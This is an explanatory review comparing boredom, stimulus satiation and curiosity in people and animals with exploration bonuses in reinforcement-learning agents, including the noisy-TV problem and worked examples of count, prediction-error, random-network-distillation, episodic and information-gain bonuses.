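# Boredom and satiated curiosity compared with exploration bonuses in artificial agents

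## What boredom, satiation and exploration bonuses are

Someone watching a television that shows only static will usually get up after a minute or so. A computer program can keep watching the same screen indefinitely if its programmers reward it for seeing things it failed to predict. One frame of static doesn't help predict the next, so the program keeps earning the reward.

Boredom is the ordinary name for what moves the person. The reward that holds the program in place is an exploration bonus, which engineers add so that a learning program will try unfamiliar parts of its surroundings instead of repeating whatever has worked so far. Comparing the two raises the practical question of whether boredom works as a built-in off-switch for curiosity, one that exploration bonuses lack. "Off-switch" can mean several different things, and an animal or a program may have one of them and lack another,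 so the terms need to be defined first.

### Boredom

*The Unengaged Mind*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, defines boredom as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity", and most reviews of the subject start from this definition. The article then restates it in terms of attention. A bored person cannot keep their attention on the information that a satisfying activity would need, notices this, and attributes it to their surroundings. The information can be internal, such as one's own thoughts, so a person alone in an empty room is not necessarily bored.

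Boredom in this sense is an unpleasant, passing state in which a person wants to be engaged but the present activity does not engage them. *Boredom Proneness and Self-Control as Unique Risk Factors in Achievement Settings* gives the example of a student bored in a lecture, who has no wish to engage with it but may badly want to do something else. Gurrieri, Gambini and colleagues (2026), in *Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders*, describe a listless form of boredom and an agitated one, in which the person looks for new stimulation.

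Boredom proneness is a person's lasting tendency to become bored, which researchers measure by questionnaire. This trait is easily confused with the state of being bored at a given moment. Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli (2022), in *Same Same but Different*, warn that the two correlate only moderately, and that people who score high do not necessarily get bored sooner in a dull situation. They suspect that the questionnaires partly measure how badly someone copes with boredom. They also distinguish how boring a situation is from how bored a person is in it, since someone watching a tedious film may be happily planning the evening instead of feeling bored.

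Apathy, fatigue and depression can also keep a person from doing much, and from the outside they look similar to boredom. They differ mostly in what the person wants. A bored person wants something better to do, whereas an apathetic person has less motivation and may not take up a better activity when offered one. A tired person has a sense of effort or depletion and wants rest. Depression brings sadness, hopelessness and a loss of interest in nearly everything. In Wolff and colleagues' simplified account, depressed people also blame themselves for their lack of enjoyment, while bored people blame the situation.

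These states are harder to tell apart in people than in theory. Boredom is closely associated with apathy, depression and lapses of attention, and Gurrieri and colleagues note that most of the evidence for distinguishing them comes from self-reports at a single point in time. Fatigue and boredom can also occur together. Wolff and colleagues' explanation is that a tired person has the energy for fewer activities, so they are less likely to find one they would like among those they can still do. The states are even harder to distinguish in animals, because an observer can see that an animal has stopped responding but cannot tell from that alone which state is responsible.

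### Satiation, habituation and curiosity

Researchers who study animals therefore use terms that describe behaviour rather than experience. Stimulus satiation is a decline in an animal's response to a stimulus caused by exposure to it, and the response recovers after time away from the stimulus. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, in an animal or in a model of one. Habituation is the broader term because it covers startle responses as well as exploratory ones such as sniffing.

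Animals that have just visited one arm of a T-shaped maze tend to choose the other arm next. *The role of habituation in hippocampus-dependent spatial working memory tasks* describes how habituation could produce this behavior. A new arm attracts exploration but loses some of that attraction when the animal visits it, so the other arm is then more attractive. The animal could therefore alternate between arms without planning an efficient search.

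Satiation and habituation are different from fatigue. Suppose an animal gradually stops pressing a lever that turns on a light, then starts again as soon as the light comes on in a different place. The animal could evidently still see and press the lever, but it had lost interest in the light in its original position. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* treats this specificity as the deciding test for habituation. The decline also reverses, at least partly, when the stimulus is absent for a while, though *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* lists effects that can last for days or weeks, such as a faster decline the second time.

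Curiosity is the motivation to explore and find things out. Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, tie it to gaps people perceive in their own knowledge. People may want to fill a gap for an immediate purpose, such as looking up a train time, or for no purpose. Seiler and Dan compare boredom to hunger, which almost any food will relieve, and curiosity to an appetite for a particular food. In their account, nobody is bored and curious at the same moment, although the same person can be prone to both.

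Machine learning researchers use words like "curious" and "boring" more loosely. When they call an agent curious, they often mean only that its reward includes a bonus for surprise. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) similarly write in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that what is novel "becomes old and boring with time", which inside the program means only that the bonus shrinks.

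### How a bonus enters the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, and picks an action. It then receives a new observation and a number called the reward. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. The policy starts out more or less random, and training adjusts it over many rounds so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Training aims to increase the total reward over time, so an agent can learn to walk down an empty corridor if there is a large reward at the end.

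The trouble starts when rewards are rare. Take a maze that pays 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. Until the agent stumbles on the exit, every action looks equally worthless and the training procedure has nothing to work with. Even after finding one way out, an agent that only repeats what has paid before will never find a shorter one. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the general dilemma as a choice between actions that the agent already knows to be good and actions that would be informative about future gains. A crude remedy is a steady dose of random actions. An exploration bonus is more selective. The agent's own program computes an extra reward for visiting the new or the uncertain and adds it to the reward from the task:

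r = external reward + β × bonus

Here r is the total reward the agent trains on, and β is a weight the programmer chooses. If an unexplored corridor carries a bonus of 0.5 and β is 0.1, the agent gets 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for entering it, which is small but more than it gets in a familiar corridor, where the bonus has shrunk. The new corridor's bonus also shrinks as it becomes familiar, so the agent moves on and may reach the exit, where the reward of 1 outweighs any bonus.

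Training acts on r as a whole, so the bonus becomes as much a part of the agent's goal as the exit. Any extra reward can draw an agent away from its intended task. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) argue in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an exploration bonus that persists may pull the finished policy away from the best solution to the original task. They want bonuses that are large early on and fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings.

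The programmer can end exploration by lowering the bonus weight β on a schedule or setting it to zero. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) describes an agent that estimates future task reward and future bonuses separately and combines them only when it chooses an action, so setting β to zero immediately removes the bonuses from its choices. But the timing then depends on a person or a schedule, not on what the agent has learned. A built-in off-switch would have to lower the bonus itself in response to the agent's experience.

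### Irreducible randomness and the noisy TV

Some bonuses fall with experience in most places but not in front of static. A coin illustrates why. Someone who tosses an unfamiliar coin a thousand times finds out whether it is fair, but the next toss is as hard to predict as ever. The tosses removed the reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty about the coin. What remains is aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that no amount of further data removes.

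A noisy TV is a source of endless irreducible randomness, which researchers use to test whether a curious agent gets stuck. Suppose an agent in a maze receives a prediction-error bonus equal to how wrong its forecast of the next observation was. The walls soon become predictable, and the bonus for looking at them falls. Then the agent comes to a television playing white noise. As Bhaskara and Wang (2026) explain in *Curiosity-Critic*, the pixels at one moment are independent of those the moment before, so the forecast stays wrong however long training lasts, and the bonus stays high. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the agent standing there and making no further progress through the maze. Burda and colleagues describe a version in which the agent can switch to a random channel, which lets it produce its own surprises on demand.

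How closely trained agents match this pure case depends on the kind of bonus, the size of β, and what else the environment offers.

Whether there is anything to learn from an event depends on the learner as well as the event. Burda and colleagues point out that lawful events can cause the same problem as random ones, because they look like noise to an agent with a poor learning algorithm or too partial a view of what is going on. Similarly, a lecture in Hungarian is full of structure, but a listener who knows no Hungarian gets very little from it. Seiler and Dan use this point to explain how chaotic surroundings can bore people as monotonous ones do, since both give people little information they can use.

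### Three meanings of "off-switch"

The person who walked away from the static may have seen enough of it, or may have realised that there was nothing in it to find out. Neither explanation implies that they had lost interest in television, let alone in everything. So an off-switch for curiosity could mean at least three things.

Local satiation is the loss of interest in one source through exposure to it. For example, someone plays a new song twenty times in a week and then cannot stand to hear it. They still want to hear other music, and they may enjoy the song again in a month or two.

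Noise rejection is loss of interest in a source because there is nothing to learn from it. Suppose someone writes down the winning lottery numbers every week, hoping to find a pattern, and gives up after some months. Familiarity can hardly be the reason, because nearly every draw is new. If the same person would have kept going much longer with a puzzle that had a solution, they gave up on the lottery numbers because there was nothing to learn from them.

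Global satiation is a drop in the overall urge to explore once the explorer has learned enough. A newcomer to a town may try a different street every evening. A year later, they walk home the same way each day and are content, even though there are streets they have never seen. This contentment distinguishes satiation from boredom. A bored person by definition still wants to be engaged, so someone who is bored with one thing can still have as strong an urge to explore as before, or possibly a stronger one.

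A drive can have any of these without the others. Someone flicking through television channels tires of each programme within a minute and keeps flicking all evening, which is a great deal of local satiation and no global satiation. A small child may turn away from static at once and then ask for the same bedtime story for the fortieth time. That is noise rejection with hardly any local satiation. In a program, the reverse combination is easy to build. A count bonus shrinks as the number of visits to a state grows. Provided the program counts all static as one state, the bonus for static falls exactly as fast as the bonus for anything else, and the agent spends as many visits on the static as on a place where it could learn something. (If the program counts every new pattern of pixels as a new state, the static never becomes familiar at all.)

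Whether local satiation adds up to global satiation depends on the size of the world. In a maze of ten rooms, an agent that loses interest in one room after another ends up with no interest in any of them. If the maze always has another room, the same bonus keeps the agent moving forever. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses based on information gain, which is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works, converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about its environment. The agent is then globally satiated, but this happens only in a world it can get to know.

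Animals and artificial agents also differ in how long a loss of interest lasts. An animal's response to a stimulus recovers at least partly after a break. A plain count bonus never recovers, because the visit count only goes up. An episodic bonus, which rewards what is new within one run, recovers fully at the start of every run, when the program wipes the episodic memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) contrasts episodic bonuses with ones that score novelty against the agent's lifelong experience.

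Experiments that repeatedly expose an animal to one stimulus provide evidence about local satiation. Tests of noise rejection should offer a choice between something learnable and something random that is equally familiar, because watching someone leave the noise is not enough. Studies of captive animals, and of people shut in with nothing to do, provide evidence about global satiation, because they show whether the urge to explore fades when the surroundings run out of surprises or shifts to whatever is left. Questionnaires measure the trait, so they provide only indirect evidence about a switch that works from minute to minute, and brain recordings show more easily that someone has disengaged than why. In simulated agents and robots, experimenters can read the bonus directly and test for all three effects, but only in the drive that the programmers wrote.

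## Theories of what boredom signals

Most psychologists who study boredom think it is useful because it gets people to stop what they are doing and try something else. They disagree about what triggers it, which matters for the comparison with exploration bonuses. If boredom responds to a lack of anything to learn, it will turn people away from television static, but if it responds only to repetition, it might not, because every frame of static is new.

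### Too little information

The simplest proposal is that people get bored when their current activity gives them too little information. In *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016) suggest that because information is so important for long-term reward, people may have come to value it for its own sake, through evolution or development. If so, a well-rewarded task could still be boring once there is nothing left to learn from it. In their experiments, people gave up some reward to keep learning.

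Seiler and Dan start from the same proposal when they compare boredom to hunger and curiosity to appetite. Boredom starts when a person is taking in too little information, largely regardless of what they already know, and pushes them towards almost anything else, including unpleasant pictures and electric shocks. Curiosity pulls them towards whatever would fill a particular gap in their knowledge, even when their surroundings are interesting enough. A patient in a waiting room might leaf through a magazine out of boredom, then turn to one article because its headline on the cover made them curious.

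If boredom and curiosity work this way, they should affect what people know in different ways. People who are easily bored but not very curious should know a little about many unrelated subjects, and curious people who rarely get bored should know a lot about a few. Seiler and Dan point to a study of people browsing an online encyclopedia, in which some jumped between very different articles and others kept to closely related ones. This fits the prediction, but Seiler and Dan infer the boredom from the jumping, so the study is weak evidence that boredom caused the jumping.

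Bench and Lench (2013), in *On the Function of Boredom*, propose instead that boredom arises when a person's emotional response to a situation fades. Their theory is the closest to stimulus satiation, and it implies that bored people will choose something emotionally different even if it is worse. In a later experiment, people bored by a run of pleasant pictures tended to choose unpleasant ones, and people bored by unpleasant pictures chose pleasant ones. A theory based only on information does not predict this switch, since more pictures of the same kind could have been just as informative.

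### Opportunity cost

A person can do only a few demanding things at once, so doing one means giving up others. The value of the best alternative is the opportunity cost of the current task. *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues, 2013) proposes that the unpleasant feeling of mental effort tracks this cost rather than the draining of a physical resource. The theory also covers boredom. As *Inattention over time-on-task* explains, the value of persisting with one task generally falls over time while the value of the alternatives rises, so boredom should grow the longer someone keeps going.

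The marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, is a rule for when an animal should leave a food patch that is running out. The animal gets the most food over time by leaving when its rate of gain in the patch falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time.

Suppose a bird gets 10 berries from a bush in the first minute, then 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the next full bush is two minutes away:

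- If it leaves after two minutes, it gets 18 berries every four minutes, or 4.5 per minute.
- If it leaves after three minutes, it gets 24 every five minutes, or 4.8 per minute.
- If it leaves after four minutes, it gets 28 every six minutes, or about 4.7 per minute.

The bird should leave after three minutes, because a fourth minute would bring only 4 berries, less than its average of 4.8 per minute. If the next bush were seven minutes away, the best average would be about 2.5 berries per minute, so the bird should stay for the fourth minute. When the bird should leave a bush therefore depends on what else is around.

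Geana's group applied the marginal value theorem to information instead of food in *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem* (2016). Their simulated agent visits a series of patches. Each patch produces numbers scattered around a hidden average, and the agent earns more the better it predicts them. The hidden averages are scattered around one overall average, so the agent also learns something about the other patches from each one it visits.

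In this model, the reward in a patch rises over time because the agent's predictions improve, but the information gained falls. The agent's estimate is a running average, so the second number moves it by half of the prediction error and the twentieth by only a twentieth. An agent that maximized only its current reward would have reason to stay, whereas one that also values information leaves early, learns the grand average faster, and makes better first guesses in each new patch. Under some settings, it also collects more reward overall. The group suggests that boredom could signal that the current activity provides less information than the alternatives would.

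The model also predicts that agents stay longer as the end of the task approaches, because they have less time left to use what they learn. People playing a game built on the model did the same. Someone could therefore become less bored with a kind of task over time, which a theory based on repetition alone would not predict. The group limits its conclusions to the period before the learner knows its world well.

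### A decision to stay or leave

Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, turn the idea into a fuller model. An action has an ordinary value Q, which is the reward the agent expects from it given what it knows now. It also has a value of information, VOI, which is the extra reward the agent can expect later because of what the action teaches it:

total value = Q + VOI

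VOI = Gain × Need

Gain is how much the agent's choices in a situation would improve on average if it took the action and saw the result, so it is zero when the result could not change any choice. Need is how often the agent expects to be in that situation again, with later occasions counting for less.

Their example has two slot machines. One always pays 1. The other starts at 0, and its payout rises or falls by 1 each round with equal probability, whether or not anyone plays it. The agent has been playing the steady machine and must decide whether to check the drifting one. Suppose it expects three more rounds after this one and counts them all equally.

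After two rounds, the drifting machine pays −2, 0 or 2, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its average payout is still 0, so the agent gives up an average of 1 in immediate reward by checking it. But if the machine pays 2, which has a probability of 1/4, the agent would switch and gain 1 per round. The Gain is 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 and the Need is 3, so the VOI is 0.75. The total value of checking is 0 + 0.75 = 0.75, which is less than the 1 from the steady machine, so the agent stays.

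After four rounds, the drifting machine has a 4/16 chance of paying 2 and a 1/16 chance of paying 4. The Gain is now 4/16 × 1 + 1/16 × 3, or about 0.44. If the agent again expects three more rounds, the VOI is about 1.31, which is more than 1, so it leaves. With only two rounds to go, the VOI would be about 0.88 and it would stay. (These figures leave out the value of being able to switch again later, and the model makes a similar simplification.)

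The agent left the steady machine, which had not changed, because it had become less certain about the other one. In this model, boredom rises when the current task is worth little, when the alternatives are worth a lot, or both.

The same paper distinguishes fatigue, which signals the value of pausing to work through what one already knows, from boredom, which signals the value of looking for something new to learn. Hard tasks should therefore be more tiring and easy ones more boring. A theory based on effort alone would not easily explain why easy tasks are boring. Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024), in *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, note that people usually prefer the least effortful option and will sometimes forgo money or time to get it, so they should be happy with a task that demands almost nothing.

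Agrawal and colleagues also simulate a maze in which the rewards move around every few trials. There they approximate the value of information with a simple formula:

VOI = U₀ × (1 − e^(−kN))

N is the number of trials since the agent last visited a place, U₀ is the maximum value, and k reflects how often the world changes. The VOI drops to zero when the agent visits, then recovers. With k at 0.2, the VOI reaches 18% of the maximum after one trial and 63% after five. This is local satiation with recovery, much like an animal's renewed response to a stimulus after a break. It doesn't lead to global satiation, because the agent always has a reason to return. If k were zero, each place would lose its value after one visit and never regain it.

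Opportunity cost does not fully explain boredom. *In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) points out that effort and fatigue may also signal rising opportunity costs, so these costs alone do not explain why someone feels bored rather than tired. The paper adds that people who are often bored tend to have trouble starting anything else, which is odd if boredom signals that something else would be better.

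### Attention and meaning

*The Unengaged Mind* (2012), by Eastwood and colleagues, traces boredom to a failure of attention. This puts part of the cause inside the person, so disrupting someone's attention should make them more bored even if the task stays the same. Consistent with this, Agrawal and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment in which people distracted by noise during a comprehension task felt more bored than people who did it without the noise.

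Lapses of attention may not always come before boredom. Danckert and Elpidorou describe a study in which people repeatedly rated their boredom during a task that required sustained attention. Early in the task, mistakes seemed to lead to boredom, but later, boredom also predicted further mistakes. They also note that military drone operators have to pay close attention and still report being bored. People can evidently pay attention without being engaged in a way they find satisfying.

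Westgate and Wilson (2018) explain boredom by both attention and meaning. In their model, people get bored when a task is too demanding or leaves them too much attention to spare, or when it doesn't serve a goal they care about. People found the same task less boring when good performance earned donations to charity. This is hard to explain by information alone, since the donations gave them nothing new to learn from the task.

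Agrawal and colleagues can explain the result by treating meaning as reward. They treat attention similarly. A task that is too hard is worth little because the person will probably fail, and one that is too easy wastes the chance to do something else at the same time. But explaining meaning this way still requires explaining where people's goals come from, and they acknowledge that models of this kind generally take goals as given.

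### A middle zone of engagement

The sociologist Orrin Klapp argued in 1986 that people get bored both when information is too repetitive and when there is too much of it to make sense of. Danckert and Gopal (2024), in *Boredom as information processing*, explain that Klapp thought repetition and variety could each be good or bad, depending on whether people can find meaning in the information, and so did not reduce boredom to a single scale from too little information to too much. Repetition can be good, as in a family ritual, or banal, and variety can help people learn and adapt or be mere noise.

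Danckert and Elpidorou develop the idea of a middle zone into a theory of how boredom works. A person compares their actual level of mental engagement with the level they desire, and boredom is one signal that the two do not match. The desired level depends on the person's goals, so someone reading a detective novel on the beach may be satisfied with a level of engagement that would bore them at work. In *The Anatomy of Boredom*, Elpidorou compares this to how the body regulates its internal state, both by acting in advance to keep errors small and by correcting them afterwards.

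Danckert and Gopal cite two experiments in which boredom was highest at both extremes. In Westgate and Wilson's simulated air traffic control task, people were most bored when they had very few or very many planes to keep apart. In a rigged game of rock, paper, scissors, people either won or lost every round, and boredom was highest among those who felt they had very little control or a great deal.

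Neither experiment shows that noise is boring. A game that someone always loses is as predictable as one they always win, so a lack of information could explain the boredom in both cases. The air traffic results fit the attention theory just as well, because too many planes can overwhelm a person's attention. Danckert and Gopal say that Klapp's theory has had little direct testing, and that a proper test would vary the amount of information while controlling for meaning, challenge and perceived control.

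The middle-zone theory is also easy to fit to results after the fact. If someone is bored, one can always say they wanted a different level of engagement. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest avoiding this problem by changing how much engagement people expect before giving them tasks that vary in how repetitive they are. If the theory is right, the same repetitive task should be more boring for people who expected more engagement.

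### Where the predictions differ

Three situations help distinguish the theories: pure noise, a task that is rich but meaningless to the person doing it, and a dull task with better or worse alternatives. An example of the second is learning the elaborate rules of a card game that one doesn't care about and will never play.

| What triggers boredom | Pure noise | Rich but meaningless task | Do alternatives matter? |
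|---|---|---|---|
| Too little information in the current activity | Boring | Not boring while the person is still learning | No |
| Less information than elsewhere | Boring if other activities offer more | Not boring unless other activities offer more | Yes |
| Opportunity cost | Boring if something better is possible | Boring if it brings little reward and will not help with later choices | Yes |
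| Failed attention | Boring once attention slips | Not boring while attention is engaged | Not directly |
| Failed attention or lack of meaning | Boring | Boring | Not directly |
| Departure from a middle zone | Boring if it lasts | Depends on the engagement the person wanted | Only by changing what the person expects |

Nearly all of these theories predict that static will become boring, so finding that people walk away from it does little to decide between them. Wolff and colleagues propose that boredom occurs when reward prediction error, the gap between expected and actual reward, is at a minimum. Static gives no reward, so it produces no such error and should be boring. The prediction is less certain for a slot machine with random payouts, because its errors never go away. The machine should be boring if "minimum" means as low as the errors can get, but not if it means close to zero.

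The theories' predictions differ more for the meaningless card game. The plain information theory predicts that the game will hold someone's interest for as long as they keep learning, but Westgate and Wilson's model predicts boredom. Agrawal and colleagues' model also predicts boredom, because the rules will not come up again and the Need is therefore zero. Their model is less able to explain why people enjoy learning trivia they will never use, unless the enjoyment counts as a reward.

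Danckert and Elpidorou describe an experiment in which people sat with only their thoughts to occupy them. Some sat in an empty room, and others sat in a room with things to do, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle, that they were not allowed to touch. The second group was more bored, although they had more to look at. This result counts against the plain information theory and fits the opportunity cost theory well. It does not rule out the middle-zone theory, since the puzzle may have raised people's expectations of how engaged they could be.

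The theories also differ over what happens to someone who has learned everything within reach. If boredom comes from a lack of information, this person should be badly bored, even if they would gain little by moving on. If it comes from a comparison with the alternatives, they should be content as long as they are sure there is nothing better to do. On the middle-zone view, their boredom would depend on whether they came to want less engagement.

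### Whether "information" covers too much

Seiler and Dan acknowledge that giving monotony and noise the same explanation may seem unintuitive. The two are opposites in entropy, the usual measure of information, which is the average unpredictability of a message. A message that repeats one letter twenty times has an entropy of zero, while one with twenty different letters, each equally common, has about 4.3 bits per letter. Static is far closer to the second. If "low information" describes both the repeated letter and static, a critic could say that the term just means "boring".

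They reply that only information a person can use counts. A monotonous scene contains little information, and noise varies a great deal but in ways the person cannot decode.

The reply answers part of the objection, but "decode" is not quite the right word, because someone listening to a list of random digits can understand and write down every one. The listener can't use them to predict the next digit or to learn about anything else. Information gain captures this better. It is close to zero for one more toss of a familiar fair coin, which is noisy, and also for one more toss of a familiar two-headed coin, which is monotonous.

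Information gain also predicts, more exactly, that neither coin should be boring at first. Danckert and Gopal similarly note that monotony can be informative, because repeated events can help a person work out how likely those events are. Danckert and Elpidorou tie boredom partly to how fast prediction errors are changing, an idea close to learning progress.

The objection is stronger where Seiler and Dan suggest that attention, agency and a sense of meaning may all be linked to a person's ability to decode. If a lack of meaning counts as a failure to decode, the theory can explain boredom with the card game as easily as interest in it. The theory can't rule anything out without a measure of decoding that is independent of how bored the person is.

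### What theory alone cannot settle

Boredom may not track the value of information, even if it would be useful for it to do so. Computing that value exactly is impossible in most realistic tasks, and Agrawal and colleagues leave open how the brain might estimate it. They suggest that it could use shortcuts, including the kind of count-based bonus that engineers give to artificial agents. A brain using such a shortcut could make the same mistakes as a program, such as treating every new pattern of static as worth exploring.

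Theory also cannot establish that the feeling people report is the quantity in the model. Agrawal and colleagues mention an experiment in which a boring task raised people's ratings of fatigue more than a demanding one did, the opposite of what they would expect from their theory. They offer possible explanations, such as a badly worded scale or the effort of mind-wandering, but the theory could also be wrong.

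It is also unclear whether boredom and curiosity are two mechanisms or one. Seiler and Dan treat them as separate, with different triggers. Agrawal and colleagues leave open the possibility that they are mirror images, with boredom driving people away from uninformative activities and curiosity drawing them to informative ones. If so, an exploration bonus that fades at the right time would already do most of what boredom does. But if the two are separate, an agent with even a well-designed bonus would lack the mechanism that makes a bored person leave an activity before finding a better one.

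## Which exploration bonuses fade

Whether an exploration bonus fades depends mostly on its formula, and a small example brings out the differences between the main families.

### A box that prints noisy numbers

Suppose an agent can press a button on a box, and each press prints a number. Every number is the same hidden average plus fresh random noise. The agent starts out expecting the average to be near 0, with a variance of 1 (variance is the typical squared distance from the centre). The noise also has a variance of 1. After n numbers, the variance of the agent's remaining uncertainty about the average is 1/(n+1), which gives four possible bonuses for the next press:

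expected squared error = 1 + 1/(n+1)

information gain = ½ log₂((n+2)/(n+1)) bits

learning progress = 1/((n+1)(n+2))

count bonus = 1/√(n+1)

In the first formula, the 1 comes from the noise and the 1/(n+1) from not knowing the average. Learning progress is the reduction in expected error from seeing one more number, or 1/(n+1) − 1/(n+2). The count bonus includes the next press in its number of visits.

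| Numbers seen (n) | Expected squared error | Information gain (bits) | Learning progress | Count bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 0.069 | 0.0091 | 0.32 |
| 99 | 1.01 | 0.0072 | 0.000099 | 0.1 |
| 999 | 1.001 | 0.00072 | 0.0000010 | 0.032 |

Now suppose the average is printed on the lid, so the agent knows it from the start. The expected error is 1 on every press. Information gain and learning progress are zero on every press. The count bonus is the same as before, because it depends only on the number of presses.

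### Prediction error

A prediction-error bonus is the squared distance between the agent's forecast and what it then observes:

bonus = ‖forecast − next observation‖²

For a picture, the bonus is the sum of the squared errors of all the pixels. In a world without randomness, it falls to zero wherever the agent's model can learn the rules. At the box, it falls from 2 to just over 1 and stays there. At a box with a noise variance of 4, it would stay about four times as high. An agent with this bonus therefore stays interested in noise, and even prefers the noisier of two boxes it knows equally well.

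*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of high prediction error. The model may have seen few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack the information or capacity to predict it, or training may have failed to find the best version of the model. Only the first is a good reason to explore, but the bonus combines all four.

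In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced a version that predicts only the features of an observation that the agent can influence. It finds them by training a network to guess which action the agent took between one observation and the next. A flickering screen that the agent can't affect doesn't help with the guess, so the features leave it out. But *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) explains that the bonus still never falls if one of the agent's actions switches the screen to a random picture.

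### Counts

The usual count bonus for a state s, after N(s) visits, is:

bonus = 1/√N(s)

The bonus shrinks at every state the agent keeps visiting, but its total has no limit. The first thousand presses of the button yield a total bonus of about 62, and the first million yield about 1,998. After N presses, the total is roughly 2√N. The average bonus per press goes to zero, falling from 0.062 over the first thousand presses to 0.002 over the first million.

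Although the total bonus is unlimited, only the current bonus competes with the task at any moment. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the thousandth press adds only about 0.003 to the reward, which almost any task reward would outweigh. But if the agent has not found any task reward, even 0.003 is enough to determine what it does next, so it will keep exploring, favouring the places it has visited least.

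Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, contrast this bonus with one that gives 1 for the first visit to a state and 0 for every later visit. In a world with ten rooms, that bonus totals at most 10 and stops once the agent has visited every room.

Fading also makes a bonus harder to learn from. The same room might give a bonus of 1 early in training and 0.1 later, and an agent that observes only the room cannot predict which it will get. Creus Castanyer and colleagues therefore give the agent the visit counts as an extra input, so that it can tell where the bonus has faded.

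Counting is straightforward when there are ten rooms, but two camera images are almost never identical. Marc Bellemare and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2016. Their program keeps a model of how probable each observation is and infers an effective count, or pseudo-count, from how much one more sighting changes that probability. If the probability is ρ before the sighting and ρ′ after it:

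pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, work out a simple case with four possible labels, each of which starts with a count of one. If an agent has made six observations and two were red, the model gives red a probability of 3/10, which would rise to 4/11 after another red. The formula gives a pseudo-count of exactly 3, for the two sightings plus the initial count of one. With a more complicated model, an image the agent has never seen can have a pseudo-count above zero if it resembles earlier ones.

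### Imitating a random network

Random network distillation replaces the question of what will happen next with one that always has a definite answer. The program creates a neural network f with random settings and never changes it. It trains a second network, f̂, to imitate the first on the observations x that the agent has made so far. The bonus is the imitation error:

bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

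The program computes the bonus after the observation arrives, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could have predicted the observation. Suppose f is the rule 3x − 1 and f̂ can be any straight line. Two different numbers from the box are enough to determine the line, and if training fits it exactly, the bonus is zero from then on, even though the numbers are still unpredictable. Burda and colleagues conclude that their method removes two of the four causes of error, randomness and an inadequate model, since the designer can ensure that f̂ is able to match f.

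The toy version also illustrates an objection that "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" discusses. Once the line fits, it fits every number, including ones the box has never printed, so the bonus would be zero for something completely new. The paper tests whether real networks overgeneralise like this by training the imitator on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. The error on unseen images of that digit fell as the number of training examples grew, which is how a measure of novelty should behave.

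This bonus fades for observations that resemble earlier ones. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a television flicking randomly between a few preset pictures would soon stop producing a bonus, but one that showed an endless series of new pictures could keep the agent watching forever. Whether the bonus fades for white noise depends on how well the imitator generalises from one frame to another, not on the formula alone.

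Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much the agent's total bonuses vary, to keep it on a consistent scale. If everything becomes familiar, the divisor shrinks, which at least partly restores the size of the bonus relative to the task reward. The agent still prefers less familiar places, but its overall tendency to explore declines less than it would if the bonus were the raw error.

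### Episodic bonuses

An episodic bonus comes back because its designers want it to. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, argue that a bonus that fades for good has a serious drawback. Once a place has lost its novelty, the agent has no incentive to go there again, even if it is the way to somewhere unexplored. They give their agent a memory that starts each run empty, and they base the bonus on how closely the current observation resembles those already in memory:

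episodic bonus ≈ 1/√(similarity to observations from this run)

The sum of similarities serves as a count for the current run, so a place the agent has visited thousands of times in earlier runs gives the same bonus as a brand-new one if it is equally new in this run. At the box, if a run lasts ten presses and the program treats all the numbers as one state, a simple episodic count bonus falls from 1 to 0.32 during the run and then starts again at 1. Each run gives a total bonus of about 5, so a hundred runs give about 502, compared with 62 from a lifelong count bonus over the same thousand presses.

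*Never Give Up* multiplies the episodic bonus by a second factor based on random network distillation, which tracks novelty over the agent's whole life. This factor stays between 1 and 5, so it can increase the bonus when lifelong novelty is high but can't reduce it below the episodic amount. The episodic bonus therefore remains after lifelong novelty runs out.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that their bonus never vanishes and that exploring becomes part of what the agent learns to value. To address this, they train one network to act under a range of bonus weights, including zero. A person who wants the agent to stop exploring has to select the zero weight.

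### Information gain

Caron and colleagues show that an agent can estimate the information gain from an action before taking it:

expected information gain = uncertainty about the next observation − uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the rules

The next number from the box has a variance of 1 + 1/(n+1), which would be 1 if the agent knew the average. The bonus in the example is half the logarithm of the ratio between these two variances. When the average is written on the lid, the variances are equal, so the bonus is zero even though the numbers remain unpredictable.

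The exact calculation is impractical for large networks, so programs often train several models on the same experience and base the bonus on how much their predictions differ. When an agent watches static, all the models should eventually predict that every pixel is random, and the bonus should disappear.

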